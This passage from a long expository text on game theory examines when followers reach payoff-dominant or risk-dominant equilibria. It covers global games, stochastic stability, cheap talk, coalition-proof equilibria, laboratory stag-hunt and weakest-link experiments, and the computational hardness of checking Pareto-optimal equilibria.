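A hunter whose reading is just under 4 would hunt stag if he could count on the other to do the same. But the other's reading is about as likely to be above his own as below it, so there is almost an even chance that it is above 4 and the other will hunt hare. Stag is then worth only slightly more than 2, while hare is worth almost 4, so he should hunt hare too.

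Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that the other will also hunt hare at readings a little below 4. The same reasoning then applies to still lower readings. If the difference between the two errors has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading above which a hunter must choose hare falls from 4 to about 3.83 in the first round of reasoning, 3.69 in the second and 3.56 in the third. In the tenth round, it drops below 3, the value of a hare in the original stag hunt.

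The process stops at 2, because a hunter with that reading who thinks the other equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from either choice. The same argument, starting from the low readings, shows that a hunter must choose stag at any reading below 2. The product test gives the same boundary, because the deviation losses are $4 - x$ at stag and $x$ at hare, which are equal when $x$ is 2.

When the errors are very small, both hunters can be practically certain that a hare is worth about 3 and that they would both be better off hunting stag. They hunt hare anyway because they lack common knowledge. Each knows roughly what the other saw, and roughly what the other thinks he saw, but the errors accumulate, so the faint possibility that hare is worth more than 4 affects what they do when it is worth 3. For any value between 2 and 4, they both get less than they would have by hunting stag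 together.

Few people would go through ten rounds of this reasoning, and smaller errors require more rounds. Morris and Shin reply that nobody has to, because a hunter who treats the other's choice as a coin toss and chooses the best response takes the same action. They call this the Laplacian action, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely.

The argument requires some chance that each action is best regardless of what the other hunter does, because otherwise its first step fails. It also requires the hunters' errors to be private. If the designer publishes the exact value of $x$ and it lies between 0 and 4, the game is common knowledge again and both equilibria are possible again. A designer who wants the hunters to choose stag therefore has a reason to publish reliable figures, though this doesn't guarantee that they will.

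### Second derivation: rare mistakes in a population

Risk dominance also emerges among followers who hardly reason. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random mutations keep disturbing the process.

In a version with eleven hunters, each hunts once a day with each of the other ten. The next day, each does what would have been best against the others' latest choices, except that with 1% probability he makes a mistake and does the opposite. Stag is the better choice for a hunter who saw at least eight of the other ten hunt stag.

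If everybody hunts stag, one or two mistakes on the same day do no lasting harm. If three hunters make a mistake on the same day, the eight who kept to stag each see only seven others doing the same, so they switch to hare, and the rest soon follow. Getting back from hare to stag takes mistakes by nine hunters on the same day.

Three or more mistakes happen on about one day in 6,400, so the population typically hunts stag for some 18 years before it collapses to hare. Returning to stag takes nine or more mistakes in a day, which happens about once in 50 trillion years, so the population spends almost all its time at hare. If we make mistakes rarer, both switches become rarer, but the return to stag does so much faster, because its probability falls roughly with the ninth power of the mistake rate instead of the third. As the mistake rate goes to zero, the share of time spent at hare goes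 to 100%.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, gets a similar result when the players change from round to round. Each newcomer has an incomplete record of what earlier players did and usually chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically spend almost all of the long run at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, this equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

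The long run here can be too long to matter to a designer. With 1,001 hunters and the same 1% rate, about 250 would have to make a mistake on the same day to end stag hunting, and normally only about ten do. If those hunters start at stag, a trader who builds the smokehouse will have retired long before they switch. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Glenn Ellison's observation that such switches can take extremely long, as well as later work showing that they take less time when a population can move through closely spaced intermediate states.

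The result also depends on how people make mistakes. The same paper reports a theorem by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any stable state of the process without mistakes can be the one that survives. In the example of the eleven hunters, suppose a hunter who means to hunt hare errs with probability $\varepsilon$, but one who means to hunt stag errs only with probability $\varepsilon^4$. Leaving stag still takes three mistakes, which now has a probability of order $\varepsilon^{12}$, while leaving hare takes nine, with a probability of order $\varepsilon^{9}$. Leaving stag is now the rarer event, so the population ends up at stag almost all the time. It is plausible that people experiment less when they are doing well.

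Replacing best replies with imitation can have a similar effect. If hunters meet in random pairs and copy whoever earned most, two hunters who try stag by mistake and happen to meet will earn 4, which is more than any hare hunter earns, so others will copy them.

### More than two followers or two actions

The product test applies only to two-by-two games. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten use the tracing procedure. It starts from a rough guess about what each player will do, then gradually gives more weight to the players' actual plans until the plans form an equilibrium. If the procedure ends at one of the two equilibria being compared, that equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

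Risk dominance can be intransitive. Equilibrium A may risk-dominate B, and B may risk-dominate C, even though A doesn't risk-dominate C. Pairwise comparisons then can't rank the candidates. Payoff dominance is always transitive because each follower's preferences are transitive.

The two approaches to risk can also disagree. Van Damme shows this with a stag hunt for $n$ hunters. A hunter who chooses stag gets 1 if all the others choose it too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare always gets $x$, which is between 0 and 1.

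Harsanyi and Selten assume that each hunter puts some probability $z$ on all the others hunting stag, and hunts stag himself if $z$ is above $x$. Outsiders treat every value of $z$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so they expect him to hunt stag with probability $1 - x$. The probability that all $n - 1$ others do so is $(1-x)^{n-1}$, and stag is risk-dominant if this is greater than $x$. In a global game, a hunter at the borderline instead treats every number of others hunting stag, from 0 to $n - 1$, as equally likely. The probability that all of them hunt stag is therefore $1/n$, so he joins them only if $x$ is below $1/n$.

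| Number of hunters | Highest value of a hare for stag under payoff dominance | Under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | In the global game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| **10** | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| **1,000** | 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Hume's thousand neighbours can drain their meadow only if everyone helps. Both approaches forecast failure unless staying at home is worth almost nothing, while payoff dominance, like the Pareto rule, forecasts success for any number of neighbours. The forecasts therefore differ most for large groups, the kind a government usually deals with. They differ less if the project can succeed without everyone.

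Morris and Shin point out that with more than two actions, even the outcome of a global game can depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which a designer rarely knows.

Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, offer a criterion that works for games with many actions. An equilibrium is $p$-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player believes the others will play their equilibrium actions with probability at least $p$. In the two-person stag hunt, stag is 3/4-dominant and hare is 1/4-dominant, so hare requires less confidence that the other player will choose the same action. Shin and colleagues prove that players without common knowledge must play an equilibrium if its $p$ is below a threshold called the belief potential, which depends on how their information is structured. But a large game may have no equilibrium with a low enough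 $p$, and the criterion then gives no prediction.

Requiring consistency limits any rule that selects among equilibria. A rule is consistent if, when some players commit to their part of the solution, the others' part is still a solution of the game that remains. Van Damme reports a theorem by Norde and colleagues (1996) that Nash equilibrium is the only consistent concept that always gives an answer and has a lone player choose what is best. Their proof places an equilibrium such as "both hunt hare" inside a larger game where it is part of the only equilibrium. A consistent rule must then accept hare in the stag hunt too. Zhang's rule and risk dominance are not consistent, which allows them to make sharper forecasts.

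### Designers who plan for an evolving population

Some designers face followers that can't reason about one another. The main example in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) is a physician choosing a cancer treatment. The followers are tumour cells of several types, and the treatment affects how fast each type grows. It would make little sense to assume that the cells reach an equilibrium they all prefer.

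Ganzfried instead assumes that the followers play an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a small group of mutants using any other strategy does worse than the rest. The designer picks its best policy given that the followers play such a strategy. Ganzfried defines optimistic and pessimistic versions of this solution for cases where several strategies are stable.

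Requiring stability can rule out the designer's best equilibrium. Suppose two followers of type 2 each get 1 when they meet, and every other meeting gives both sides 0. The designer gets 1 if the whole population is of type 1 and 0 if it is of type 2. A population of type 1 is in equilibrium, because a lone mutant of type 2 does no better than the rest. This equilibrium, which an optimist would count on, is unstable because mutants of type 2 gain when they meet each other, while type 1 never gains, so the mutants spread. Only type 2 is stable, and the designer gets 0. Zhang's rule also selects type 2 here, since the followers get more there.

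In the stag hunt, evolutionary stability doesn't select one equilibrium. A few hare hunters among stag hunters do worse than the rest, and so do a few stag hunters among hare hunters, so both equilibria are stable. A trader who has to pick one of the three policies would still choose B in the optimistic version and C in the pessimistic one. Evolutionary stability doesn't separate the equilibria because Ganzfried's definition covers only small groups of mutants. Stochastic stability does separate them, by comparing how large a group it takes to upset each one.

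An evolutionarily stable strategy may also not exist. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium but no such strategy, and Ganzfried excludes such cases by assumption. For the cancer model he uses a different condition, under which no mutant cell type can grow from very small numbers. Unlike an earlier model, his also allows extinct cell types to have negative growth rates. He cautions that the difference in the patient's quality of life between the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of requiring stability.

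### When each forecast is plausible

Talk can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but only if followers have no reason to mislead each other. Aumann's hunters have such a reason, because each gains when the other hunts stag, regardless of their own choice. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag.

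Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, show in a global game that the effect of talk depends on whether a hunter who chooses hare cares what the other does. If such a hunter doesn't care, there is an equilibrium in which both truthfully report their readings and hunt stag whenever the reports suggest that a hare is worth less than 4, compared with less than 2 without talk. If each hunter instead gains from the other's choosing stag, no equilibrium with fully honest reports achieves this. A designer who wants to know whether talk will help should therefore look at what a follower gets when it plays safe and the others don't.

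With three or more followers, talk can also break up an equilibrium that all of them prefer. In an example of van Damme's, follower 3 can either end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let followers 1 and 2 play. If both take action $a$, all three followers get 2. If both take action $b$, they get 3 each and follower 3 gets nothing. If their actions differ, everyone gets nothing. The equilibrium worth 2 to everyone payoff-dominates the one in which follower 3 ends the game. But followers 1 and 2 would both gain by privately agreeing on $b$. Follower 3 can foresee this and may end the game to take the safe 1.

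History matters at least as much as talk. Members of a group that already hunts stag have good reason to expect each other to keep hunting it, and the evolutionary models imply that they may do so for a very long time. A trader who arrives in such a village should probably build the smokehouse, even though hare is risk-dominant. Risk dominance is the more natural forecast, and the fur workshop the better bet, for strangers who can't talk, who each have only a rough private idea of the payoffs, or who adjust to what they see others doing after a disruption.

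The trader doesn't need to be certain of either forecast, because the smokehouse is better than the workshop whenever the probability of stag is above 59%. Each hunter needs to be 75% sure of the other before hunting stag. So a trader who thinks it 65% likely that the hunters will hunt stag should build the smokehouse, but a hunter who is only 65% sure of a partner would hunt hare.

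## Whether followers reach an equilibrium they all prefer

The Pareto rule assumes that followers will not stay in an equilibrium if there is another that all of them prefer. The usual justification is that followers can talk to each other. In a stag hunt, if both hunters would rather hunt stag, one can propose it and the other can agree, and then neither gains by breaking the agreement alone. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) disagree both with economists who assume that communication leads players to an equilibrium that is Pareto-efficient among the equilibria and with those who dismiss talk as worthless because it doesn't directly affect payoffs.

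### What a promise is worth

Robert Aumann gave the best-known argument against relying on talk in 1990. His version of the stag hunt has these payoffs:

| | Follower 2 hunts stag | Follower 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Follower 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

As in the earlier version, each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself, so he will promise to hunt stag even if he doesn't intend to. The other hunter knows this, so their agreement, in Aumann's words, "conveys no information about what the players will do", a claim Charness (1998) set out to test in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*. The promise therefore makes hunting stag no less risky, and a hunter should do it only if he is at least 7/8 sure that the other will too.

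Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. A promise to hunt stag in Aumann's game is not self-signalling. It would be if hare hunters did better together, for example because two people can drive hares into a net. A hunter who planned to hunt hare would then want the other to do the same, and would have no reason to promise stag.

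Farrell's reply to Aumann, which Charness takes up, depends on when the hunter speaks. Aumann's hunter decides what to hunt before he speaks, while Farrell's speaks first and decides afterwards. If he has promised to hunt stag and expects the other hunter to believe him, he gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so he keeps it. The other hunter can work this out and so has a reason to believe him. On this view, a promise is more credible if it comes before either hunter has begun to prepare.

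Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt stag. In an experiment by Charness, letting one of two players send a message brought substantial coordination on the better equilibrium. People may lie less than the theory allows, as Farrell and Rabin also note.

Even when nobody has a reason to lie, talk doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If listeners ignore all messages, speakers have no reason to make them informative, so listeners are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with a round of cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when people share a language and have compatible interests, because listeners would start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. But they conclude only that talk often matters, and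 deny that it generally leads to efficiency.

### Agreements that a smaller group would break

With three or more followers, an agreement also has to survive deals within the group. The strictest test is the strong Nash equilibrium mentioned earlier, which Aumann proposed in 1959. It requires of a profile $a^*$ that, for every group $S$ of followers and every joint action $a_S$ the group could switch to,

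$$J_i\big(\pi, (a^*_{-S}, a_S)\big) \ \le\ J_i(\pi, a^*) \quad \text{for at least one member } i \text{ of } S.$$

Groups of one make $a^*$ a Nash equilibrium, and the group of all followers makes it weakly Pareto optimal among all outcomes.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain why this requirement is too strong. It rejects an agreement because of a deviation that the players would not stick to. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it rules out mutual defection because both players would be better off moving jointly to cooperation. But each would then want to defect again, so the joint move does not threaten the original equilibrium.

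Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, count only deviations that would last. They have in mind players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Their definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

- With one player, an action is coalition-proof if it is the player's best action.
- With more players, a profile is self-enforcing if every smaller group's part of it is coalition-proof in the game that remains when everyone outside the group keeps to the agreement.
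- A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for every player.

With two followers, the only smaller groups are the individuals, so a profile is self-enforcing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, with each follower's action a best reply to the other's. It is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. In a finite game without randomisation, Zhang's test imposes the same condition once ε is small enough. His rule therefore has a sound basis when two followers can talk, because it discards the equilibria they could replace with another agreement that neither would break.

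With three followers, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Moreno and Wooders (1998) use a version of matching pennies in which three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, followers 1 and 2 get 1 each and follower 3 loses 2. Otherwise, followers 1 and 2 lose 1 each and follower 3 gets 2.

The game has an equilibrium in which followers 1 and 2 show heads and follower 3 shows tails. Neither of the first two can produce a match by switching alone, and follower 3 does not want a match. The payoffs always add up to zero, so no other outcome is better for everyone, and the equilibrium passes Zhang's test. But if followers 1 and 2 switch to tails together, each gets 1 instead of −1, and neither wants to switch back. Follower 3 would then switch to heads, the pair would do the same, and the switching would continue. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, even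 if the players randomise independently.

Moreno and Wooders suggest that followers 1 and 2 would toss one coin and both show the side it lands on, while follower 3 tosses a separate coin. All three then match half the time, and everybody breaks even on average. A designer using Zhang's rule would have expected follower 3 to win every round.

The two conditions can select different equilibria. In van Damme's three-follower example from the previous section, Zhang's rule keeps only the equilibrium worth 2 to everyone. This equilibrium isn't coalition-proof, because followers 1 and 2 would take the private deal worth 3 to each. In the coalition-proof equilibrium, follower 3 foresees the deal and ends the game, so everyone gets 1.

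Followers' freedom to talk fully supports the rule only when there are two of them. With a thousand followers, any of almost half a million pairs might find a private deal, and the designer would have to check larger groups too.

### Pairs who cannot talk

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people reach the better equilibrium, which the theory leaves open. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts in pairs. The players couldn't communicate, and they changed partners between rounds.

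Three of these experiments used a game equivalent to the hunters' original stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. About 60% of the 110 players chose stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. By the eighth round, however, nobody chose stag in some sessions and everybody did in others.

In the earlier example, the trader should build the smokehouse if the hunters are more than 59% likely to hunt stag. In laboratory experiments, the average share of players who choose stag is almost exactly 59%, although this is not quite the same as the chance that both players in a pair choose it. The trader would learn more from watching this village for a few days than from the laboratory average.

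Dal Bó and colleagues use the size of stag's basin of attraction to explain the differences between games. This size is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. It is 1/4 in the hunters' game, and stag is risk-dominant when it is larger than 1/2.

Most of the earlier experiments had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once for fifteen rounds, with a new partner in each round. Two stag players always got 90 points each and two hare players 60 each. The games differed in what the players got when their choices didn't match. These are six of the sixteen:

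| Hare player's points if the other plays stag | Stag player's points if the other plays hare | Size of stag's basin | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.62 | 73% | 91% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

The Pareto rule predicts stag in every row. It predicts well at the bottom of the table and very badly at the top, and the gap widens as players gain experience. Most players chose stag in eleven of the sixteen games in the first round, but in only seven in the last. In the four games with a basin above 0.6, more than 90% chose stag in the last round.

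Risk dominance doesn't reliably predict which equilibrium players reach either. Stag is risk-dominant in the third row, yet most players ended up choosing hare. In another game with a basin of attraction of 0.57, one session rose above 90% stag while another fell below 20%. The size of the basin had little effect when hare was risk-dominant but a large effect when stag was.

A dislike of gambling doesn't explain why people avoid stag. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another group in chances to win a fixed prize, a method meant to make players indifferent to risk, and that group behaved much the same. Whether people played one game or many did matter. When players faced only the game in the second row of the table, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level, although hare was risk-dominant. The earlier experiments, with one game at a time, also had more stag play at middling basin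 sizes than the sixteen-game design. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace, but the direction of the effect was the same in every design.

Meeting the same partner again also seems to help. Among the earlier experiments with a basin of 1/5, stag play was more common in those where the same two people met more often. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

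### Larger groups

The clearest failure of the Pareto rule comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as effort. A player's payoff in dollars is

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest number in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own number}).$$

If everybody picks the same number, nobody gains by changing it alone. Each step up costs a player 10 cents without raising the group's lowest number, and each step down saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven equilibria in pure strategies, and all the players rank them the same way. Everyone gets $1.30 if they all pick 7 and $0.70 if they all pick 1. The Pareto rule leaves only the equilibrium at 7.

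According to *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004), the lowest number in the tenth round was 1 in all seven sessions, which had 14 to 16 players each, and 72% of the players were choosing it. Pairs who played the game together almost always ended up at 7.

The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. Picking 7 earns a player 60 cents more than picking 1 if all the others pick 7, and 60 cents less if any of them picks 1. A player should therefore pick 7 only if it's at least 50% likely that all the others will. That means being 50% sure of a single partner, but 95% sure of each of fourteen others who decide independently.

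The contrast between small and large groups doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Weber reports a similar one in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination*, where he lowered every payoff by 40 cents, which meant a player who picked 7 could lose money. But the pairs did well partly because each player kept the same partner throughout. Brandts and Cooper note that when van Huyck and colleagues changed partners at random, players chose significantly lower numbers in the final round.

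These are the conditions of Hume's meadow, where one neighbour's absence spoils everyone else's work. Brandts and Cooper call this kind of production a worst-case scenario, and coordination should be easier when a project can survive a few defectors. But in large groups that couldn't talk and depended on their weakest member, players ended up at the worst of seven equilibria, although the Pareto rule predicted the best.

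### Adding messages

Communication can prevent such failures, at least between two players. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, used a stag hunt with a basin of 1/5. Without messages, the players overwhelmingly chose hare. When both could send a message before choosing, they always reached the equilibrium they both preferred, but when only one could, they sometimes did not.

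It makes sense that one message isn't enough here. A hunter who announces stag may reassure the other, but still doesn't know whether the other believed the message, and needs to be 80% sure before hunting stag. Two messages let each hunter reassure the other.

But more talk isn't always better. In games with an additional, cooperative strategy, Cooper and colleagues found that messages from one player made the better equilibrium more common, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures. A designer who lets followers talk should therefore consider what else they might agree on besides the equilibrium it intends.

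### A manager with four employees

Most of these experiments have followers but no designer. Brandts and Cooper added one in a game that comes closer to the setting of the Pareto rule. A firm has a manager and four employees. Each employee chooses how many hours to work hard, $E_i$, from 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The manager sets a bonus rate $B$ for each hour of the lowest effort in the firm. The payoffs, in an experimental currency, are

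$$\text{employee } i: \ 200 - 5E_i + B \min_j E_j, \qquad\qquad \text{manager}: \ 100 + (60 - 4B) \min_j E_j.$$

At any bonus rate above 5, any effort level is an equilibrium if all four employees choose it, and they all prefer the equilibrium in which they work 40 hours. At a rate of 6, the lowest the manager may set, each employee gets 240 if they all work 40 hours and 200 if they all work none.

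A manager who trusted the Pareto rule would therefore offer the lowest bonus rate and expect 40 hours from everyone and a profit of 1,540. A pessimistic manager would expect no effort at any bonus rate and a profit of 100.

Brandts and Cooper had the employees play ten rounds at a rate of 6, with the experimenters acting as manager. In the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 firms. The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the firms for ten more rounds. At a rate of 6, adding an hour of effort is worthwhile only if an employee is at least 94% sure that each of the other three will add it too, assuming they decide independently. The required certainty falls to about 85% at a rate of 8, 79% at 10 and 71% at 14.

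Of the 38 firms that were stuck at zero and got a higher bonus, 15 had all four employees working 40 hours in the twentieth round, and 11 were still at zero. The size of the increase made no clear difference. All four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 stuck firms whose bonus rate rose to 14, and in 8 of the 14 whose rate rose to 8 or 10. In the firms that kept the bonus rate of 6, lowest efforts did not improve.

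This seems to conflict with the finding that larger basins lead to more stag play, since the largest bonus also gives high effort the largest basin. Brandts and Cooper suggest that the increase worked mainly as a signal. After ten bad rounds, the employees all knew they would be better off working, but they didn't know when to start. When the bonus rate changed, each could expect the others to try. Whether the firm then recovered depended largely on how many employees raised their effort a lot at once.

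Firms often stayed in the better equilibrium after the experimenters cut the higher rate that had led them to it. The rate fell from 14 to 10 or back to 6 in 19 firms, and the lowest effort in 10 of them was the same nine rounds later. In the firms that went back to 6, average effort fell sharply but stayed above its original level. A group's history can thus keep it in the good equilibrium as well as in the bad one.

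In their next experiment, Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, had a fifth participant take over as manager after ten rounds at a rate of 6. Employees could now see only the lowest effort in their firm, which makes it harder for one of them to lead by example. Some managers could only set the bonus. Others could also send the employees messages, and in a third group of firms the employees could write back to the manager but not to one another. These are the averages over the remaining twenty rounds:

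| | No messages | Manager to employees | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest effort, firms in Cleveland** | 5.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| **Lowest effort, firms in Barcelona** | 3.5 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| **Lowest effort, all firms** | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.1 |
| **Bonus rate, all firms** | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| **Manager's profit, all firms** | 183 | 376 | 446 |

Messages raised effort a great deal, although managers paid about the same bonuses with and without them. The smallest cells have only six firms in Cleveland and seven in Barcelona, but the order is the same in both cities.

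Even when managers and employees could message each other, managers earned less than a third of the 1,540 they would have expected under the Pareto rule. They spent part of the difference on higher bonuses, and lost most of the rest because employees worked about half the hours that would have been best for all of them. Without messages, profits were much closer to the 100 that a pessimist would expect.

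Simple messages worked best. Brandts and Cooper had assistants classify what the managers wrote, and estimated how each type of message changed effort, controlling for effort in the previous two rounds. Asking for effort was associated with 33% more profit, and so was drawing attention to the bonus, usually with a hint that it was generous. Pointing out that everyone would gain was associated with 19% more. Raising the bonus by one point slightly reduced profit, because it cost more than the extra effort brought in. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison in the table, because the managers chose what to write and when, and those who wrote good messages may have been better at the job in other ways.

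In this experiment the manager wanted the same equilibrium as the employees, so the employees had little reason to doubt a request to work harder. The experiment is less informative about a designer like the trader with a fur workshop, who profits when the hunters settle for hare and would have no reason to help them coordinate. Under the Pareto rule, such a designer should expect the followers to move to the equilibrium they prefer. Yet in 22 of Brandts and Cooper's 86 firms, the lowest effort stayed at zero in every round after the tenth, even though each of the four employees would have earned more if they had all worked.

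## Why finding or checking Pareto-optimal equilibria is computationally hard

Suppose a designer is confident that its followers will leave any equilibrium if they would all prefer another. To apply the Pareto rule, it still has to work out which equilibria pass that test. This was easy in the stag hunt, but for some games of moderate size, the fastest known methods could take longer than the age of the universe.

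Suppose there are ten followers with five actions each. The designer can check that a profile is an equilibrium by comparing each follower's action with its four alternatives, which takes 40 comparisons. One other equilibrium that every follower prefers is enough to show that an equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. But to show that it is Pareto optimal, the designer has to rule out every other profile, of which there are almost 10 million. If the followers can randomise, there are infinitely many.

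Complexity theorists classify questions by how quickly the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem. A method is fast if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. The best-known example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. A question is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that such questions have no fast method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Hardness describes the worst case, so many individual games can still be easy to solve.

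### A formula turned into a game

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, turn any logical formula into a symmetric two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium worth 0 to each player, and it also has one worth 1 to each exactly when the formula can be made true.

In the formula "p or q, and not p", p and q are statements that may be true or false. Logicians call its two conditions, "p or q" and "not p", clauses. The only way to meet both is to make p false and q true.

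Each player has nine actions. It can assert "p", "not p", "q" or "not q". It can challenge the other player on one of the two statements or on one of the two clauses. Or it can opt out, an action called f. The words "assert" and "challenge" only help to remember the payoffs, since both players choose once and simultaneously. With $n$ statements in the formula, a player gets the following:

| Player's action | Opponent asserts something | Opponent challenges | Opponent opts out |
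|---|---|---|---|
| **Assert** | 1, or −2 if the assertions contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| **Challenge on a statement** | 2, or $2-n$ if the opponent's assertion is about that statement | −2 | −2 |
| **Challenge on a clause** | 2, or $2-n$ if the opponent's assertion meets that clause | −2 | −2 |
| **Opt out (f)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both players opt out, each gets 0, and a player who switched alone to anything else would get −2. So (f, f) is an equilibrium for every formula.

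Now suppose each player tosses a coin and asserts either "not p" or "q", the values that make the formula true. These assertions never contradict each other, so each player gets 1. Against an opponent who plays this way, the nine actions pay as follows (here $n$ is 2, so $2-n$ is 0):

| Player's action | Opponent asserts "not p" | Opponent asserts "q" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assert "not p"** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
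| **Assert "q"** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Assert "p"** | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Assert "not q"** | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| **Challenge on p** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Challenge on q** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Challenge on "p or q"** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Challenge on "not p"** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Opt out (f)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing pays more than 1, so this is a second equilibrium, and both players prefer it to (f, f).

If we add a third clause, "not q", the formula can never be true. A player can now challenge the other on that clause. Neither "not p" nor "q" satisfies it, so the challenge always yields a payoff of 2. The second equilibrium disappears, leaving only (f, f).

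The payoffs work the same way for any formula. If the opponent makes an assertion about a given statement with probability $r$, a challenge on that statement pays $2 - nr$ on average. This exceeds 1 when $r$ is below $1/n$, so in equilibrium each player must spread its assertions evenly over all $n$ statements. The players must also assert the same values, because a possible contradiction would bring their average payoff below 1, and opting out pays 1 against anyone who stays in. A challenge on a clause pays 2 if the opponent's assertions never meet the clause and at most 1 on average if they sometimes do, so the values must meet every clause.

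Challenges never occur in equilibrium. A challenger gets at most 2 and the target at most 1, and their payoffs never total more than 0, so at least one player would do better to opt out. The players also never opt out only some of the time, because if one of them might opt out, the other does better by opting out than by making any assertion.

A formula with 100 statements and 400 clauses gives each player 701 actions, so the payoff table has about half a million cells, which a laptop can easily store. But there are about $10^{30}$ ways to assign true or false to the 100 statements, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

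### What the rule asks of a designer

Conitzer and Sandholm don't consider a designer with its own interests, but we can add one to their game. Suppose the designer gets 1 if both followers opt out and 0 otherwise. Since (f, f) is always an equilibrium, the optimistic value is 1 for every formula, so the designer doesn't need to compute it.

Under the Pareto rule, if the formula can be true, an equilibrium worth 1 to each follower eliminates (f, f), and the designer's value is 0. If the formula can't be true, (f, f) is the only equilibrium and the value is 1. Computing the value of this single policy therefore means deciding whether the formula can be true. Letting ε go to zero doesn't help, because the near-equilibria of a finite game then approach its exact equilibria. Estimating the value roughly is no easier, since it is either 0 or 1.

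Checking whether (f, f) is Pareto optimal among equilibria is therefore coNP-hard, even with two followers and a complete payoff table. If the designer could also cancel the game for a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, it would have to solve the same problem to decide whether to cancel.

The optimist's advantage depends on these particular payoffs. A designer who instead earns whatever follower 1 earns has an optimistic value of 1 if the formula can be true and 0 if it can't. A pessimist with the original payoffs has no advantage over a designer who uses the rule, because the pessimist's value is also 1 only if (f, f) has no rival.

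Listing all the equilibria and comparing them does not avoid the difficulty. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that their game has exactly one more equilibrium than there are ways to make the formula true, so even counting the equilibria is hard. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that telling whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard.

The followers have the same problem as the designer, because they can't agree to play the better equilibrium until one of them finds values that make the formula true. Until then they have good reason to opt out, and a designer who expects (f, f) would be right even though the rule predicts the better equilibrium. In games like this one, the harder the values are to find, the harder the rule is to apply and the less plausible its forecast is. Even after finding the values, the followers might not use them, because opting out also pays 1 against an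 opponent who makes assertions and is much safer against one who doesn't.

Followers who adjust their actions one at a time can take a long time to reach any equilibrium. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) recalls this for potential games, in which every series of improvements by single players eventually ends at an equilibrium. In the worst case, the number of improvements grows exponentially with the size of the game.

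### Pareto optimality among all outcomes

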